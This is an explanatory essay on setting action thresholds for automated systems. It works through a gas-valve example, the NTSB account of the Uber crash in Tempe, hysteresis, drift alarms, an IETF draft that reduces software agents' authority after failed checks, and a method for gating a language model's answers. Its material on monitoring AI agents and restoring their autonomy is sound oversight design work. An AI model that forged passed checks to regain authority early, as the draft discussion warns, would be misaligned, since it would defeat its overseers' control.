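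The plant could make the same mistake if it used repair invoices to label past leaks. An invoice records a repair, but it may not show when gas began to escape, and a small leak that closed by itself leaves no invoice, so a score calibrated on invoices predicts repairs rather than leaks. Before using a supplier's thresholds, the plant should replay its own incidents with its own definition of a leak and check that the score ranks them well.

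### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's experimental automated system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its mind about what she was:

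| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
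| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system did not use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her several times as a stationary object that had just appeared. It first planned to steer around her, and detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The system then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this in any emergency, defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when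 the second began.

The second ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The rules then allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. Because it no longer could, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The one-second suppression of braking is the best-known part of the design, but the loss of the pedestrian's tracking history probably mattered more. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up under Uber's limits, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to between 31 and 35 miles per hour. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits. These rough figures are based on the recorded speeds and leave out the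 time the computer and brakes needed to respond. They suggest that the system could have stopped the car if it had predicted the pedestrian's path by then.

The design also had too few safeguards against its own mistakes. Uber had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy. The only remaining protection was the operator, who was looking at her phone. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

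The gate was still flawed despite those findings, because it held back the action and sent no warning when the design relied most on a person. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision. Uber also made the Volvo's own safety systems available during automated driving.

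If a plant waits for a second gas reading before closing the valve, it should warn the operator when the wait begins and include the wait when checking that the valve can close in time. It should record correct but late closures as failures, because a table that only sorts closures into right and wrong would list them as successes.

### Flicker and hysteresis

A score near a threshold can cross it repeatedly even when the conditions being measured have not changed. Suppose the score for one faint trace of gas runs 0.006, 0.007, 0.005, 0.007, 0.006, 0.008. With a single warning threshold of 0.00625, the operator gets three warnings about the same trace.

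Hysteresis solves this with two thresholds, one for entering a tier and another for leaving it. If the governor starts a warning at 0.00625 but ends it only when the score falls below 0.003, the same readings produce one warning that stays on. The gap has to be wider than the noise, which an engineer can measure by recording scores while conditions stay the same. If those scores vary over a range of 0.003, a gap of 0.00325 is just wide enough.

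The threshold for entering the tier should stay at the level justified by the consequences of missed leaks and false alarms, because raising it would delay the response to a real leak. Lowering the exit threshold reduces flicker and only makes some warnings last longer than necessary. Averaging the last few scores or requiring several high scores in a row also reduces flicker, but both slow the first response. For a fast hazard, that delay could be worse than the flicker.

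Closing the valve needs no exit threshold, because the governor never reopens it. Switching rapidly in and out of the act tier is a bigger problem for a machine that can both start and stop on its own, such as a warehouse robot.

Hysteresis also cannot compensate for a system that discards its evidence, as Uber's did. The plant's model might label a cloud of gas as a leak and then as a planned release. The governor should keep the earlier readings when the label changes, and treat repeated relabelling as a reason to warn someone.

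### Noticing a change

Each tier produces its own evidence, and it arrives at a different speed:

- **Act:** technicians inspect the line after each closure, so the company learns within a day or so whether there was a leak.
- **Warn:** the company can measure how many warnings were real leaks, how many of those the operator caught, and how many requests passed their deadline.
- **Observe:** nobody checks most of these cases, so the evidence comes from random inspections and may take a month to build up.

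The quickest sign of a wrong threshold is a change in how often the governor takes each action, which the company can check before it knows any outcomes. In the replay of 1,000 incidents, the governor closed the valve in 29%, warned in 51% and only logged the other 20%. In a week with 200 incidents, the company should expect about 58 closures, though chance variation means the number will usually fall anywhere from 45 to 71. Eighty closures would need an explanation, but the threshold might still be right, because there may have been more leaks than usual.

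Another sign is a shortage of comparable past cases. Opoku and Banahene give each past run a weight wᵢ for its similarity to current conditions, and calculate an effective sample size:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Suppose the plant has 1,000 past incidents, but only 20 happened in wind as strong as today's. If those 20 share 80% of the total weight equally and the other 980 share the rest equally, the threshold rests on an effective sample size of about 31. The governor should therefore request approval more often until the wind drops.

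Weekly checks create the same problem as testing many thresholds on one set of data. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a year of checks has a 93% chance of at least one. A running total avoids this. Suppose the plant accepts that 23% of closures are wrong, as in the replay. It starts the total at 1, multiplies it by 1.385 after each wrong closure and by 0.885 after each right one, and raises a drift alarm if the total ever reaches 20.

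If the true error rate is still 23%, the average multiplier is 0.23 × 1.385 + 0.77 × 0.885, which is 1, so the total does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If the error rate rises to 50%, the alarm comes after about 30 closures on average. If it rises to 35%, the alarm comes after nearly 90.

This alarm becomes slow to respond after a long run without trouble. After 290 closures at the expected error rate, the total has typically shrunk to about 0.004. If the error rate then jumped to 50%, the total would take about 55 extra closures to recover. Restarting the total every month or so keeps the alarm sensitive, but each restart adds a further false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

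### Tightening quickly and relaxing slowly

When an alarm goes off, the simplest response is to reduce the system's authority immediately and restore it gradually. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) describes such a rule for software agents. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted this one as a standard. The version of 24 August 2026 expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

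Zagarella's rule works on levels of required assurance. For an agent's actions, these run from acting alone, through drafting an action for a person to confirm, to waiting for a person's authorisation. The rule has three parts:

1. If a check on the agent's work fails, the requirement for that class of action rises by one level immediately.
2. If the share of passed checks stays above an upper threshold for a set number of review cycles, the requirement may fall by one level.
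3. If the share lies between a lower and an upper threshold, nothing changes.

The third part applies hysteresis to the agent's authority instead of to a single score. The draft gives no values for the thresholds, the number of cycles or the sample size. It is also unclear about what triggers the first part. In one place a single failure is enough, while in another the pass rate must be below the lower threshold. If one failure is always enough, the lower threshold is unnecessary.

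The choice between these triggers has large effects. Suppose an agent loses its authority after one wrong action and regains it after a run of correct actions under supervision. If errors are independent and someone checks every action, the average results are as follows:

| Error rate | Correct actions needed in a row | Actions before the next error | Actions under supervision | Share of actions taken alone |
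|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 65 | 60% |
| 1% | 300 | 100 | 1,939 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 1,000 | 350 | 74% |

Under the 300-action rule, an agent that exactly meets a 1% error budget would act alone only 5% of the time, so the rule would in effect impose a much stricter budget than the owner approved. For closing the gas valve, the threshold that minimises losses makes 23% of closures wrong. At that rate, even 20 correct closures in a row would almost never happen, and the valve would nearly always need an operator.

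The draft justifies the rule on the grounds that a missed safety event does more harm than a period of extra checking. That holds when waiting is safe, as it usually is for a payment or a deleted file. At the plant, requiring approval for closures after one false alarm would leave gas flowing while the operator decides. The urgent correction there is to lower the closing threshold after a missed leak.

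The owner should therefore define for each class what counts as a failure and which way to move the threshold. A single wrong reopening or breach of a hard condition should end the system's authority immediately, while a single false closure should only count towards the drift alarm. The check results that restore authority also need protection, because someone who can forge passed checks can restore it early. Zagarella requires the controller to verify the chain of records first and to treat every check in a broken chain as failed.

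### Conformal Selective Acting

A drift alarm can show that an existing threshold has stopped working. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use the same kind of running total to find an acceptable threshold while the system is in use. Their method is for a language model that one organisation, such as a hospital, runs and keeps retraining on its own data. The organisation sets an error budget α for the answers it releases, and a program checks every answer.

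1. The method keeps a separate total for each of 15 candidate thresholds, all starting at 1.
2. After each answer that a threshold would have released, it multiplies that threshold's total by 1 + λα if the answer was right and by 1 − λ(1 − α) if it was wrong. The stake λ depends on earlier results.
3. A threshold qualifies when its total reaches 300.
4. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has qualified. If none has, it releases nothing.

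If a threshold's true error rate is at or above the budget, its total does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 300 is at most 1 in 300. The chance that any of the 15 thresholds qualifies falsely is therefore at most 5%.

The resulting guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning it covers every moment of use at once. The error rate among released answers stays below the budget plus a margin that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number released. With the settings used in the benchmark tests, the guarantee holds with at least 80% probability. It also requires that more confident answers are wrong less often, and that once a threshold becomes safe, it stays safe or worsens by no more than a declared allowance.

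The guarantee allows the error rate to exceed the budget by a margin, which can be large early on. In a mathematics test with a 40% error budget, the error rate among released answers reached 57.7% at one point, but Khosravi and Huo counted no violation because it was within the margin. An owner who needs the error rate to stay under the budget from the first action cannot rely on this guarantee alone.

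In another test, a medical model answered 4,000 questions from HEAD-QA, a collection of Spanish health licensing exams, with retraining after every 100. The researchers then replayed the answers in shuffled order to make streams of 20,000.

| Error budget | Share of answers released | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | None released |
| 25% | 0% | None released |
| 30% | 90.9% | 27.2% |

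The model was wrong 28.5% of the time with no filter, so it already met the 30% budget. At that budget, the method held back about one answer in 11 and lowered the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. At 20% and 25% it released nothing, which Khosravi and Huo present as the correct response to a model that cannot meet the budget. That is less clear at 25%, because a simple fixed threshold in the same test released 82.3% of answers with a final error rate of 24.0%, although its running error rate exceeded the budget in 15 of 20 repetitions. An acceptable threshold may therefore have existed, but with too small a margin for the method to confirm it.

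A 30% error budget is useful for comparing methods. If the budget is far below what the model can achieve, every careful method releases nothing and the comparison can't separate them. If it is near the model's own error rate, a careless method exceeds it and an overcautious one releases very little. The same budget would be indefensible for an action that does serious harm when it is wrong, such as reopening a gas valve or changing a drug dose, because more than one in four of the released answers were wrong. The plant can accept a similar rate for closing the valve only because a false closure does much less harm than a missed leak.

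The method also becomes much slower at stricter budgets. By the published formulas, a threshold that starts with no evidence and has no errors qualifies after about 35 answers at a 30% budget, 2,060 at 5% and 56,000 at 1%. Much of this slowdown comes from a cautious stake. With a fixed stake of 0.5, the 1% figure would fall to about 1,140, but each error would roughly halve the evidence accumulated so far. In tests on eight sets of questions, the method released answers at a 5% budget for only one, a set of school mathematics problems on which the model was already wrong only 5% of the time. Those tests repeated each set 30 times, but a plant cannot repeat its real leaks to gather evidence faster.

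Every proposal also needs a known outcome, even one the system held back. A program can check a multiple-choice answer in microseconds, but checking a pipe requires a visit from a technician. Khosravi and Huo offer a version that checks only a random share of cases. In a mathematics test with a 40% budget, checking one case in ten delayed the first qualification from about 70 cases to about 705.

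The standard version has another weakness for a plant. Once a threshold qualifies, it stays qualified, so the governor will go on using it even if the detectors deteriorate. A second version cancels all qualifications at fixed intervals and starts again, which takes roughly 100 to 400 cases each time. For moderate change, Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 cases, or sooner if the scores' average squared error stays more than 20% above its starting level. While the totals build up again, the plant would have to rely on its operators and the fixed gas trip.
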